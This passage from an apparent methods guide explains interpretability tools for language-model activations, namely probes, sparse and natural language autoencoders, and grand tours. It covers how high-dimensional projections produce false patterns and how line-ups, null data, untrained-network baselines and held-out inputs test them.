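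A probe's negative result shows only that this kind of probe could not find the property with the available data. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, each either −1 or 1, and the property holds when they are equal. Logistic regression gives both numbers a weight of zero and does no better than chance, because neither number is informative on its own. A plot of the two numbers, coloured by the property, would show one colour in two opposite corners and the other colour in the remaining two. Researchers who get a low score from a linear probe therefore often also try one with a hidden layer, despite the greater risk that it memorises the training data.

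### Searching for concepts without labels

Sparse autoencoders also search without labels, but they have done poorly in direct comparisons with probes. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 yes-or-no tasks on a Gemma model, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the original activations. After results like this, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders.

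Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these tests missed the method's main use. In each test, the researcher names a concept and the method has to detect or change it. Peng and colleagues expect a probe to do better at this, because the autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the activation. They see more promise in tasks where the researcher doesn't yet know the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. For that task, researchers trained an autoencoder on representations of headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried.

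Once a concept has a name, researchers can mark which headlines contain it and check whether those get more clicks. They no longer need the activations, so an unreliable feature does limited harm. But someone still had to choose clicks as the thing to explain, so this kind of search isn't entirely open-ended.

Sparse autoencoders can also miss small differences, for much the same reason as PCA. A common version minimises

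‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, the z's are the strengths of the features and λ is the price of using them. Suppose an input shifts the activation by a along a direction that only one feature could represent. With strength z, that feature leaves an error of (a − z)² and costs λz, and the total is smallest when z = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, it's cheapest to leave the feature off and ignore the shift.

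The features also need interpreting. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces a newer method, remarks that tools like sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". The new method turns each activation into a few paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation h into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Their measure of success is

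1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is again an average over all inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by Anthropic's model Claude, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the generated texts referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. They suspected faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. They then found such examples in the training data, without having had to prepare a probe for the user's supposed native language.

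The texts also contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 version, about 64% of claims about the theme of a passage were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details. It also describes an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which training started from deliberately false descriptions instead of Claude's honest ones. The reconstruction score was almost as good, at 0.68 compared with 0.70, although 99.3% of the claims were implausible. A good score therefore doesn't show that the text is true. The test used one small model and relatively little training data, so larger versions may do better. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone try the method on Llama and Gemma models, with a warning that explanations may be incorrect.

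### Starting from a concept

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that draws maps of sparse autoencoder features but requires the user to name a concept first. It works with Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, each with a separate autoencoder of 16,384 features. The program shows which layers' features best match the concept and helps the user refine ambiguous wording, such as "interest", which could mean a hobby or a bank rate. It then highlights the matching features on a map. The user can test whether a feature responds to new sentences, and strengthen it to see whether the model's output changes as expected.

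ConceptViz is therefore closer to a probe than to a tour, although it needs no labelled examples. It searches descriptions that a language model wrote for each feature, so it may miss a feature with a poor description. This means a failed search doesn't show that the concept is absent. Neighbouring features on the map may still suggest something the user hadn't thought of.

### From exploration to intervention

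Exploration produces ideas that a probe can test. The developer of ndisp, for example, came to suspect from his colourings that the maze network simplifies the maze from layer to layer, since dead ends and bends in a corridor don't affect the route. He published this only as a hypothesis, but it's specific enough that a probe could test it.

1. **Explore.** Colour several layers for many mazes, and note that dead ends seem to fade in the later ones.
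2. **State a hypothesis.** Turn the impression into a claim that could be wrong, for example that later layers represent dead ends in the same way as walls.
3. **Probe.** At each layer, train a probe to tell walls from corridors, leaving out the dead ends. Then apply it to dead ends in new mazes. If the hypothesis is right, the probe should call them corridors in early layers and walls in later ones. Comparing squares at the same position in different mazes would rule out the shortcut of recognising the position.
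4. **Intervene.** In a late layer, replace the activation of a dead end with that of a wall. The mouse's next move should stay the same. The same replacement on the route to the cheese should change it.

The last step needs care when a network stores information more than once. According to the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026), removing a single direction doesn't test whether the network needs the information. If an analyst erased one of the 11 cheese channels and the mouse still found the cheese, the network might be relying on the other ten. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether the information is still there.

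An intervention can also raise new questions for exploration. Mini and colleagues thought their edits had less effect than moving the real cheese because they had missed some of the places where the network tracks it. Based on his hypothesis, the developer of ndisp suggested another explanation, that by the layer they edited, the network may already have discarded parts of the maze that didn't seem to lead to the cheese, so it could no longer find a route to them. If he is right, editing an earlier layer should make it possible to send the mouse to more places.

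## What exploration misses and what it invents in high dimensions

An analyst who explores without a hypothesis can overlook a pattern that exists or see one that doesn't. Both errors become more likely as the number of dimensions grows. A random tour mostly leads analysts to miss real patterns, because nearly all of its views look alike. If they search for striking views instead, their errors are mostly false patterns, because the search can find such views even in noise.

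### How little of the space a tour covers

A frame for p-dimensional data contains 2p numbers. Its two columns must have length 1 and be perpendicular, which reduces the count of free numbers by three. Rotating the picture on the screen doesn't produce a new view, which reduces it by one more. That leaves 2(p − 2) numbers that can vary independently, which is 2 for three dimensions, 16 for ten, and 8,188 for 4,096, the width of a LLaMA-7B layer.

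Suppose an analyst wants a collection of two-dimensional views of p-dimensional data in which every possible view lies within some small distance of one in the collection. Halving that distance multiplies the number of views needed by about 2 to the power of 2(p − 2). This factor is 4 for p = 3, 65,536 for p = 10, and a 2,465-digit number for p = 4,096.

Most patterns are visible from more than one exact angle, so a tour doesn't need complete coverage. For example, suppose two equal clusters have centres 6 units apart along one direction, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A view that includes the direction between the centres shows a clear gap. As before, a random view shrinks the distance between the centres to about √(2/p) of its true length, while the noise on the screen keeps its standard deviation of 1. Two humps are visible only if the centres are more than 2 units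 apart on the screen. The last column of the table gives the share of views in which they are, which is (8/9)^((p − 2)/2).

| Dimensions | Typical distance between the centres in a random view | Share of views with a distance above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 62% |
| 768 (the smallest GPT-2) | 0.31 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 4,096 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ |

At the earlier rate of about 1,600 random planes an hour, a grand tour in ten dimensions would show the clusters within seconds. In 768 dimensions, the expected wait is longer than the age of the universe, even counting the views the tour passes through between those planes.

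With enough points, PCA would find these clusters immediately, because the gap between them raises the variance along its direction to 10. But if many other directions vary as much or more, PCA doesn't help, and the analyst has to wander or search through projections.

### Why most views look alike

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984 that most views of high-dimensional data look roughly bell-shaped, even if the data contain clear structure. *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) states the theorem for n points x₁ to xₙ in p dimensions, with two conditions that must hold for any small tolerance ε as n and p grow.

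1. Nearly all points have about the same length. For some number σ², the share of points whose squared length differs from σ²p by more than εp shrinks to zero.
2. Nearly all pairs of points are almost perpendicular. The share of pairs for which xⱼ·xₖ is larger than εp or smaller than −εp shrinks to zero.

The points' positions then approach a bell curve with variance σ² along all but a vanishing share of directions. Much as in the central limit theorem, this happens because each position is a sum of many small contributions.

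The two clusters in the example meet both conditions. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared length of a point is about 4,105, give or take 91. The product xⱼ·xₖ is 9 for two points in the same cluster and −9 for two in different clusters, give or take 64 in both cases. All these deviations are small compared with 4,096. The theorem therefore applies to data that split perfectly into two groups, so a series of bell-shaped views is not evidence that a layer lacks structure. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) give the same warning in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* and prove that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient, for two-dimensional views as well as single directions.

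The original theorem concerns a limit, but Meckes derives a bound for a fixed number of points and dimensions. It depends mainly on B, the largest average squared position along any direction. For centred data, B is the variance of the first principal component. Let f be any measurement of a dot's position whose largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1. Unless ε is very small, the probability that the average of f over all dots differs by more than ε from its value for a bell curve is at most

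√(π/2) · exp(−(p − 1)ε² / 32B)

With p = 4,096, ε = 0.5 and B = 1, this is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, but it rises to 5% when B = 10, as in the two-cluster example. A single direction with large variance is enough to weaken the guarantee considerably.

Meckes also shows that the expected number of random directions an analyst must try before finding one whose projection is clearly not bell-shaped grows exponentially with p. The constants in this result are too loose for practical use. With B = 1, it applies only from about 364,000 dimensions upwards, so for present-day layers it describes a trend but not how many directions an analyst should expect to try.

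### What a search can find in pure noise

If random views show nothing, the next step is to have a computer search for unusual ones. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out what such a search can find in pure noise. Each of the p columns in their data is drawn independently from the same bell curve, so any structure in a view is there by chance. The result depends on the ratio p/n as both numbers grow, where n is the number of data points.

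- If points far outnumber dimensions, so that p/n approaches zero, every view looks bell-shaped.
- If the two numbers are comparable, some other shapes appear in some views, but not all shapes do.
- If dimensions far outnumber points, some view matches any shape at all.

These results hold whichever projection index the search uses, because they concern which views exist.

Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023), in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, list the exact thresholds and describe how to construct such a view. When p is larger than n, it takes only linear algebra. Choose any positions a₁ to aₙ for the points along a line, with mean zero. The direction f has to satisfy Xf = a, and the shortest solution is

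f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹a

For noise, the solution's squared length is about v/(p/n − 1), where v is the variance of the chosen positions. A valid direction must have length 1. If the solution is shorter, adding a component perpendicular to all the points brings it to length 1 without moving any dot. A projection can therefore produce any shape with a variance below p/n − 1.

When there are fewer dimensions than points, the same method works for some of the points. For any number L greater than 1, about p/L of the points can take any shape with a variance below L − 1, while the rest remain bell-shaped. The table applies these rules to noise in 4,096 dimensions. Its figures are approximate because the theorems describe limits.

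| Points | p/n | What some direction shows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 13.7 | Any shape with a variance up to 12.7, such as two tight clusters 7.1 apart |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | Any shape with a variance up to 3.1, such as two tight clusters 3.5 apart |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | A bell curve with 10% of the dots in any shape with a variance up to 4 |
| 41 million | 0.0001 | Very nearly a bell curve |

With 300 points, the false clusters are further apart than the real ones in the earlier example, which were 6 apart. They are also tighter, since all the points in each one fall on a single spot.

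More points help, but slowly. A view's departure from a bell curve can be measured by the largest gap, over all positions, between the share of dots to the left of a position and the share a bell curve would have there. When p/n is small, this gap is at most a constant times √((p/n) log(n/p)) in any view of noise. Going from 410,000 points to 41 million lowers this limit only about sevenfold. *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) proves further limits on how far views of noise, including flat ones, can depart from a bell shape when the numbers of points and dimensions are comparable.

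The theorem of Diaconis and Freedman doesn't contradict any of this. It concerns most views, whereas a search looks for the exceptions.

### Any picture from any data

Pires and Branco (2019) prove in *High dimensionality* that real data, like noise, offer no protection against misleading projections once p is at least n − 1. For any two-dimensional arrangement of n dots, some linear projection of the data matches it exactly, apart from stretching, skewing or shifting. These distortions leave clusters, gaps and outliers recognisable. The only other requirement is that the points contain no redundancy, such as exact duplicates.

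The proof starts by sphering the data. If p is at least n − 1, every point is then (n − 1)/√n from the mean, and every two points are √(2(n − 1)) apart. These distances depend only on n, so for 300 points they are always 17.3 and 24.5. Three points always form an equilateral triangle, and four always form a regular tetrahedron.

Let Z be the sphered data, and let Y be the drawing after the same treatment. The frame

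U = ZᵀY/(n − 1)

then has perpendicular columns of length 1, and ZU equals Y exactly. This works because ZZᵀ/(n − 1) only subtracts the mean when it multiplies Y, and the mean of Y is already zero. The last step converts U into a frame for the original data.

Projection pursuit normally begins with sphering. When the data have at least n − 1 dimensions, sphering turns every dataset of n points into the same regular figure, so the positions no longer contain any clusters, curves or outliers to find.

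Pires and Branco demonstrate the theorem on 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels. They drew an arbitrary arrangement of 400 dots and calculated a view of the photographs that reproduces it. Their second example uses measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. They drew an arrangement that separated the two kinds of tissue and again calculated a matching view.

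They then repeated the second example with smaller random selections of genes. With 60 or fewer, an exact match was no longer possible, but the two groups were still noticeably apart with only ten. Pires and Branco take this as a warning that the danger starts well before p reaches n − 1. The example is less clear than the theorem, because tumours and normal tissue probably differ. If the labels were random and the ten genes were pure noise, the best direction would typically put the two groups about 0.9 standard deviations apart, so they would mostly overlap.

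A test of outlier detection on the same data is more convincing. Pires and Branco generated 500 bell-shaped datasets with the same means and covariances as the real one and ran five detection methods on them. Each method should have flagged about one of the 40 simulated tumour samples. ROBPCA typically flagged 12, compared with ten in the real data. With only five genes, it typically flagged two. When there are 2,000 genes and only 40 samples, every sample has some direction along which it sits apart and all the others land on a single spot, so a method that searches through directions can make every sample look like an outlier. Two of the methods first reduce the data with PCA, and these typically flagged only two samples even with all 2,000 genes.

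### Three hundred prompts in 4,096 dimensions

Studies of language models can easily fall into this range. Suppose a researcher runs 300 prompts through LLaMA-7B and records one activation for each, at the last token. The theorem applies because each activation has 4,096 dimensions, far more than 299. One view shows the prompts as two clusters, another shows them as a ring, and another shows them spelling out a word.

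A random tour is very unlikely to come across any of these views, but an analyst can reach a misleading view simply by dragging a selected group, as in ndisp. If the activations were pure noise and the analyst had selected m of the n points at random, the centroid of the selected points would end up about

√(p(1/m + 1/(n − m)))

noise units from that of the rest. For 30 prompts out of 300, the distance is 12.3, which is twice the gap between the real clusters in the first example. The selected points separate cleanly because the direction is calculated from those very points. With 10,000 points selected at random from 100,000, the distance falls to 0.67.

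A linear probe has the same freedom. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways to label 300 prompts yes or no, and for each labelling, some set of weights classifies all 300 activations correctly. In the 1960s, Wendel and Cover showed that a flat boundary through the origin can usually separate randomly labelled points as long as there are fewer than two per dimension, or fewer than 8,192 points in 4,096 dimensions. Such a boundary exists for about 98% of all labellings of 8,000 points, but only about 1% of those of 8,400.

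Testing on held-out prompts normally reveals this overfitting, because a probe fitted to random labels classifies only about half of those prompts correctly. Tours have no such built-in check, and the analyst sees only the points that determined the view.

### More points and fewer directions

Dümbgen and Zerial give bounds that show how many more points a search needs than a single view. They compare a view of the sample with the same view of the whole population, using the share of points on one side of any straight line. With n points in p dimensions, the expected error is at most a constant times √(2/n) for a random flat view and √(p/n) for the worst possible view. In 4,096 dimensions, the second bound is 45 times the first, so it takes about 2,000 times as many points to make it equally small.

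Searching fewer directions also helps. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, examine searches that use low kurtosis to find clusters. In their model, the real structure lies in a small subspace, and all directions perpendicular to it contain only noise. They prove that if the number of points, n, is even and there are at least n − 1 noise directions, some combination of those directions projects half the points to one value and half to another, which gives the minimum possible kurtosis of 1. For the clusters 6 units apart, the kurtosis along the true direction is about 1.38, so a search through 300 points in 4,096 dimensions would choose a noise direction over the one that clearly separates the clusters.

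Checking the result on fresh data shows that it is wrong but doesn't find the right one. In their simulations, Grozavescu and Girolami used one part of the data to choose a direction and another to test it. With 12,800 test points, the true direction correctly scored higher than the false one, but the search had never returned the true direction. Doubling the number of points hardly changed what the unrestricted search found.

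If the analyst knows the right subspace, restricting the search to it removes the problem without excluding the best direction. That direction always lies inside the subspace, because mixing noise into a direction with a kurtosis below 3 only pulls the kurtosis back towards 3. Clusters are still harder to find in a larger subspace. When Grozavescu and Girolami increased it from two to 32 dimensions, the signal had to be about 2.5 times as strong for the search to find the clusters, compared with the factor of 1.4 their theory had predicted.

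An analyst who doesn't know the subspace can estimate it with PCA. With 4,096 points in 1,024 dimensions, PCA needed a signal 2.4 times as strong as a search in the known subspace did. With 262,144 points in 32 dimensions, it needed a signal less than half as strong as that search did, because PCA detects the extra variance that the gap creates, which is easier to measure than kurtosis. This comparison depends on the data varying more along the gap than in other directions. All the simulations used two simple groups, and none used a neural network. In a network, the analyst could perhaps limit the search to directions that a particular later component reads, since the weights are known.

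Other restrictions don't need an estimated subspace. Bickel and colleagues prove that if a direction uses only a few columns compared with the number of points, every view of noise looks bell-shaped again, even when p and n are comparable. That protects an analyst who combines a handful of meaningful columns. It is less useful for raw activations, where a real pattern may be spread over thousands of columns. For data that form a grid, Radojicic and colleagues use one weight for each row and one for each column instead of one for every cell. On a 64 × 64 image, this reduces the free parameters from 4,095 to 126. The method suits the grids in convolutional layers, but it would miss a pattern that needs a more complicated combination of cells.

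Limits on computation may also keep a search from finding some false patterns. In *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) study which views of noise an efficient search can find when the numbers of points and dimensions are comparable. They consider algorithms whose output changes only moderately when the data change slightly, including many common gradient-based methods. In the simplest version, only each dot's distance from the centre counts. They describe a dot's position as the sum of many small random steps, which for ordinary noise all have the same typical size, 1. A search may alter the sizes of the steps, but the average squared change at every stage cannot exceed p/n.

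With 100 points per dimension, the steps can therefore differ from 1 by only about 0.1 on average, so little false structure can appear. A pattern outside the range such algorithms can reach would suggest real structure. The result covers single directions in pure bell-shaped noise, and it doesn't describe a person dragging handles. It also rules out little when dimensions outnumber points, because the linear equations above can then produce many false shapes.

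### How far the theorems apply to activations

Activations aren't bell-shaped noise, and they rarely spread evenly over all the dimensions of a layer. This makes some of the results above too pessimistic. The theorem of Diaconis and Freedman requires most pairs of points to be nearly perpendicular, and researchers can check this directly. Let λ₁ to λₚ be the variances along the principal components. A common measure of effective dimension is

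(λ₁ + … + λₚ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₚ²)

The effective number of dimensions equals p if all the variances are the same, and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. For centred activations of similar length, the typical cosine between two activations is about 1 divided by the square root of this number. If the typical cosine is 0.1, the layer has about 100 effective dimensions, even if each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

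Large patterns are easier to see when the effective dimension is low. In a family of examples that Dümbgen and Zerial analyse, random views become bell-shaped only if no single direction holds a noticeable share of the total variance. If the first principal component holds half the variance, it also supplies about half the variance in a typical random view, so two clusters along it may well be visible. A pattern along a direction with little variance still won't be visible.

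Differences in length also cause departures from the simple theorem. Dümbgen and Zerial show that if nearly all pairs of activations are perpendicular but their lengths vary, random views approach a blend of bell-shaped clouds with different widths. For example, if half the activations are twice as long as the other half, nearly every direction has a kurtosis of about 4.1, although none of them is special. An analyst comparing these views with a bell curve would see a dense centre and long tails everywhere and might mistake them for a discovery. Scaling all activations to length 1, as Ning and colleagues did, removes this effect.

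The theorem of Pires and Branco applies to activations because it assumes nothing about their distribution. But when most of the variance lies in a few directions, the false clusters are tiny. Suppose 300 activations have a standard deviation of 1 along 100 directions and 0.01 along the remaining 3,996. Some view still splits them into two arbitrary halves, but it has to rely mainly on the low-variance directions. The gap between the halves is then only about 0.09, compared with 7.1 if the standard deviation were 1 in every direction. On a fixed scale, this view would look like a speck. A program that spheres the data or enlarges every view to fill the window would show two perfect clusters, so it helps to keep the scale visible while searching.

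Reducing the data with PCA before sphering removes the small directions, and p becomes the number of components the analyst keeps. With 512 components and 131,072 activations, as in the study of LLaMA by Ning and colleagues, p/n is about 0.004. This ratio is less safe than it looks, because the theorems on noise assume independent points and these activations came from only 64 passages. Tokens in the same passage share a topic, an author and a style. For a pattern that concerns whole passages, the relevant number of points is closer to 64, and with 512 components a search could find a projection that arranges 64 passage averages in any shape. Ning and colleagues mostly looked at the leading principal components and didn't search for shapes, so their pictures are less vulnerable to this problem. Anyone searching such data for differences between passages would need far more passages, and adding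 tokens from the same 64 would hardly help.

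## How to test a pattern that was found by looking

An analyst who stops a tour at a striking view has picked it from all the views shown so far, and an ordinary significance test doesn't account for that selection. Suppose a view of structureless data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking this striking. If the analyst had chosen the view in advance, it would be strong evidence of structure. But an hour's grand tour shows about 1,600 random planes, and the chance that at least one looks this striking, even in structureless data, is 1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 80%.

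Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 1,600 would correct for this if the analyst had made 1,600 separate comparisons. But the views between the planes also count, neighbouring views look alike, and the analyst would also have stopped for a ring, a curve or a lone outlier, so nobody knows the right number. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, connect this to an idea from the statisticians Gelman and Loken that someone who runs a single test has still made many comparisons if different data would have led them to run a different test.

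### How often viewers report false patterns

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018), Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues gave 28 students artificial data in which the researchers knew which patterns were real. Each student explored 300 or 1,000 rows of data about either online shoppers or people's sleep. The shopping data had 12 columns, and six of the 66 pairs of columns had a real correlation. The sleep data had ten columns, and five of the 45 pairs had a real correlation. After a tutorial, the students had up to 15 minutes to look at bar charts and heat maps and write down any observations they considered reliable.

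The students produced 155 usable statements. Of the 119 that claimed a pattern, 91 were false, compared with 1 of the 36 that denied a pattern. On average, more than 60% of a student's statements were wrong.

The researchers then reviewed video and eye-tracking recordings with the students to reconstruct the comparisons the students had made but not written down. They found 620, four for every statement. When the researchers tested the statements on the data the students had explored, correcting only for the number of statements, an average of 11% of the patterns that passed were false, about twice the 5% the correction is meant to guarantee. Testing on new data reduced this to around 5%, as did correcting for all the comparisons, written or not.

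The 60% is not a general error rate, because most of the possible claims about these datasets were false, and Zgraggen and colleagues warn that results may vary between people, tools and data. The more useful finding is that a test on the same data is unreliable if it ignores the comparisons in which the analyst found nothing. Nobody can list those comparisons in a tour, so the analyst needs other checks. The table shows which explanations each check addresses.

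| Check | Explanation it makes unlikely | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with null data, after the same search | Chance, and the choice among many views | A difference from the null data other than the one claimed |
| Compare with an untrained network | Structure that comes from the inputs or the network's design | A peculiarity of the chosen inputs |
| Apply the same frame to new inputs | A view fitted to accidents in the first inputs | A peculiarity of the whole collection |
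| Repeat on a different dataset | A peculiarity of one collection | A pattern the network doesn't use |
| Change the activation | A pattern with no influence on the output | An influence through some other, overlapping direction |

### Hiding the real picture among 19 others

Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, found a way to avoid counting comparisons. They treat everything a viewer might notice in a picture as a family of measurements T₁, T₂ and so on. The viewer reports a discovery when some Tᵢ exceeds a personal threshold cᵢ. The error rate that matters is

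P(Tᵢ > cᵢ for at least one i, when the data have no structure)

Nobody can list every pattern a viewer might notice, but the viewer can respond to any of them in any picture. Showing the viewer pictures of null data, which lack the structure in question, therefore measures the error rate directly. The line-up protocol turns this into a test.

1. Make 19 null datasets.
2. Draw each in the same way as the real data, and put the real picture in a random position among them.
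3. Ask someone who has never seen the real picture to choose the one that differs most from the rest.

If the real data have no structure either, the viewer picks the real picture with probability 1/20, or 0.05. The R package nullabor automates the line-up, and *Advanced plots and inference* shows how it keeps the real picture's position encrypted until the viewer has chosen. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) presented the line-up to visualization researchers together with the "Rorschach", a protocol in which a viewer looks at a series of null pictures to learn how readily they see patterns in noise.

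Several viewers can strengthen the evidence. If K viewers choose independently, the probability that at least k of them pick the real picture by chance is the sum, for j from k to K, of

C(K, j) · 0.05ʲ · 0.95ᴷ⁻ʲ

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j viewers out of K. For at least three out of five, this gives 0.00113 + 0.00003 + 0.0000003, or about 0.0012.

It is hard to make viewers' choices truly independent, though. If five viewers look at the same 20 pictures and agree completely on which is most striking, the probability of at least three correct picks stays at 0.05. Giving each viewer a new set of null pictures lowers it only to 0.04, because the same real picture appears in every line-up and may happen to be unusual. Extra viewers mainly protect against one person's inattention or odd taste.

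The analyst who found the pattern can't be one of the viewers, because they would recognise it. It also helps to ask viewers why they chose a picture. In one of Buja and colleagues' examples, the real picture shows restaurant tips and the null pictures show samples from a bell curve. The tips stand out because they are skewed and because they bunch at whole and half dollars, which are separate findings.

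A failed line-up doesn't prove there is no structure. Buja and colleagues shuffled the daily returns of a bank's shares and hid the real series among seven shuffled ones. They expected readers to have trouble finding the real series when the plots covered only the 259 trading days of 2005. When the plots cover 2,087 days, from 1998 to 2005, two bursts of volatility distinguish it from the shuffled ones.

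### Repeating the search on every null dataset

A line-up is only fair if each null dataset goes through the same search for a good view as the real data. Buja and colleagues demonstrate this with data from 72 patients with three types of leukaemia, using 3,571 gene measurements per patient. They shuffled the diagnoses 19 times, and for each shuffled set a computer looked for the view that best separated the three groups. Most of the null pictures also showed separate groups, which the theorems on false structure give reason to expect when there are far more measurements per patient than patients. The real groups were the most clearly separated, which suggests a real difference between the types. But someone who had seen only the real picture would have attributed all of the separation to that difference, when most of it came from the search.

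Pure noise can pass the test if the analyst doesn't repeat the search after each shuffle. In the earlier example of 300 noise activations with 4,096 numbers each, an analyst who selects 30 at random and drags them away from the rest gets a gap of about 12.3. If the analyst shuffles the labels but keeps the same view, the gap between the shuffled groups is typically less than 1, so the original gap looks unusual. If the analyst instead drags the groups apart again to find the best view for each shuffle, the gap is about 12.3 every time, and the original no longer looks unusual.

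When a computer does the searching, it can also do the judging. Run the search on R null datasets, count the number b that reach at least the real data's score on the projection index, and calculate

p = (1 + b) / (1 + R)

With 199 null datasets and none that match the real score, p is 0.005. This covers only patterns that the index measures.

If the analyst steered the projection by hand, repeating the search means steering through each null dataset for just as long, without knowing which dataset is real. A full line-up would turn one hour of exploration into 20 hours. For most such patterns, it's more practical to skip the line-up and test them on new inputs.

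### Null data that match the claim

Null data should lack the structure in the claim and keep everything else. Different claims therefore need different null data.

| Claim | Null data | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelled groups lie apart | The same activations with shuffled labels | The entire cloud |
| The cloud contains clusters, a ring or a gap | Bell-shaped points with the same means and covariances | The spread in every direction |
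| The network learned the pattern | Activations for the same inputs from an untrained network | The inputs and the network's design |

To make a bell-shaped point for the second row, draw a list z of p independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and calculate

x = μ + S^½ z

where μ is the mean activation, S is the covariance matrix and S^½ is the matrix that gives S when multiplied by itself.

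The test is too easy to pass if the null data lack too many of the real data's properties. For example, shuffling each column of X separately removes all correlation between the columns. Nearly any layer would stand out from such data, even if its activations formed a single long blob without clusters. Giving the null data the same covariance as the real data avoids that problem. But a viewer may still pick the real picture because of the long tails that uneven activation lengths produce, unless the analyst first scales every vector in both sets to length 1.

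Labels should be shuffled between the units that the claim is about. In one example, Buja and colleagues compared the wages of men from three racial groups, with one to 13 measurements per man. They shuffled the labels between men and kept each man's measurements together. If a claim about a language model concerns whole passages, the equivalent is to shuffle labels between passages, not tokens.

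### Patterns in untrained networks

A network can arrange its inputs neatly without having learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders against this possibility. They replaced the trained weights of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and the random networks.

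For each autoencoder, another language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features. Each description's score measured whether a language model could use it to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones. In the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control where each word received a new random representation every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model, and earlier research had found clear differences for one-layer networks and for networks trained on chess games.

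The likely reason is that a random network still passes on some of the structure of its input. The same word enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how many different tokens activate a feature, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers. In the random ones it tended to be lower, and the features didn't become more complex from layer to layer. An untrained network is thus a useful baseline only if the analyst compares the property that the claim is about. "The features are easy to describe" fails the comparison, while "later layers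 respond to more than single words" passes it.

An analyst can test a cluster found in a tour by running the same inputs through an untrained network and repeating the search. If the cluster appears again, it probably comes from the inputs or the network's design. The cluster is still real, but it is not evidence of what training achieved.

Another kind of baseline randomises the method and leaves the trained network unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of an autoencoder at or near random values while the rest learned from the activations of Gemma and Llama models. One version fixed the features' directions at random, another did the same for the inputs' effect on each feature, and a third let the directions turn by at most 37° from a random start.

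| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting named concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it may sound, because a direction that turns by 37° can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target that was perpendicular to its starting point. Even so, because the differences are small, good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

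Tests on null data don't show what a method misses, so Korznikov and colleagues also built data with known structure by combining 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, some of which appeared much more often than others. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Tours can be tested in the same way. If someone plants a cluster of known size in null data and the analyst doesn't find it, failing to see a similar cluster in the real data means little.

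### Applying the same frame to new inputs

Networks have an advantage over most subjects of statistical study, because a researcher can usually get more data by running more inputs. To test a view on them, the analyst freezes everything that went into it. This includes the frame F, the mean activation m that the program subtracted, and any rescaling. The new picture is then

Y = (X_new − m)F

without further dragging or searching. The analyst should also put the claim into numbers beforehand, such as "at least 90% of the legal texts will lie to the right of this line". If the new picture suggests a better line, testing that line requires another set of inputs. The new inputs should be whole passages that played no part in the exploration, not further tokens from the old ones.

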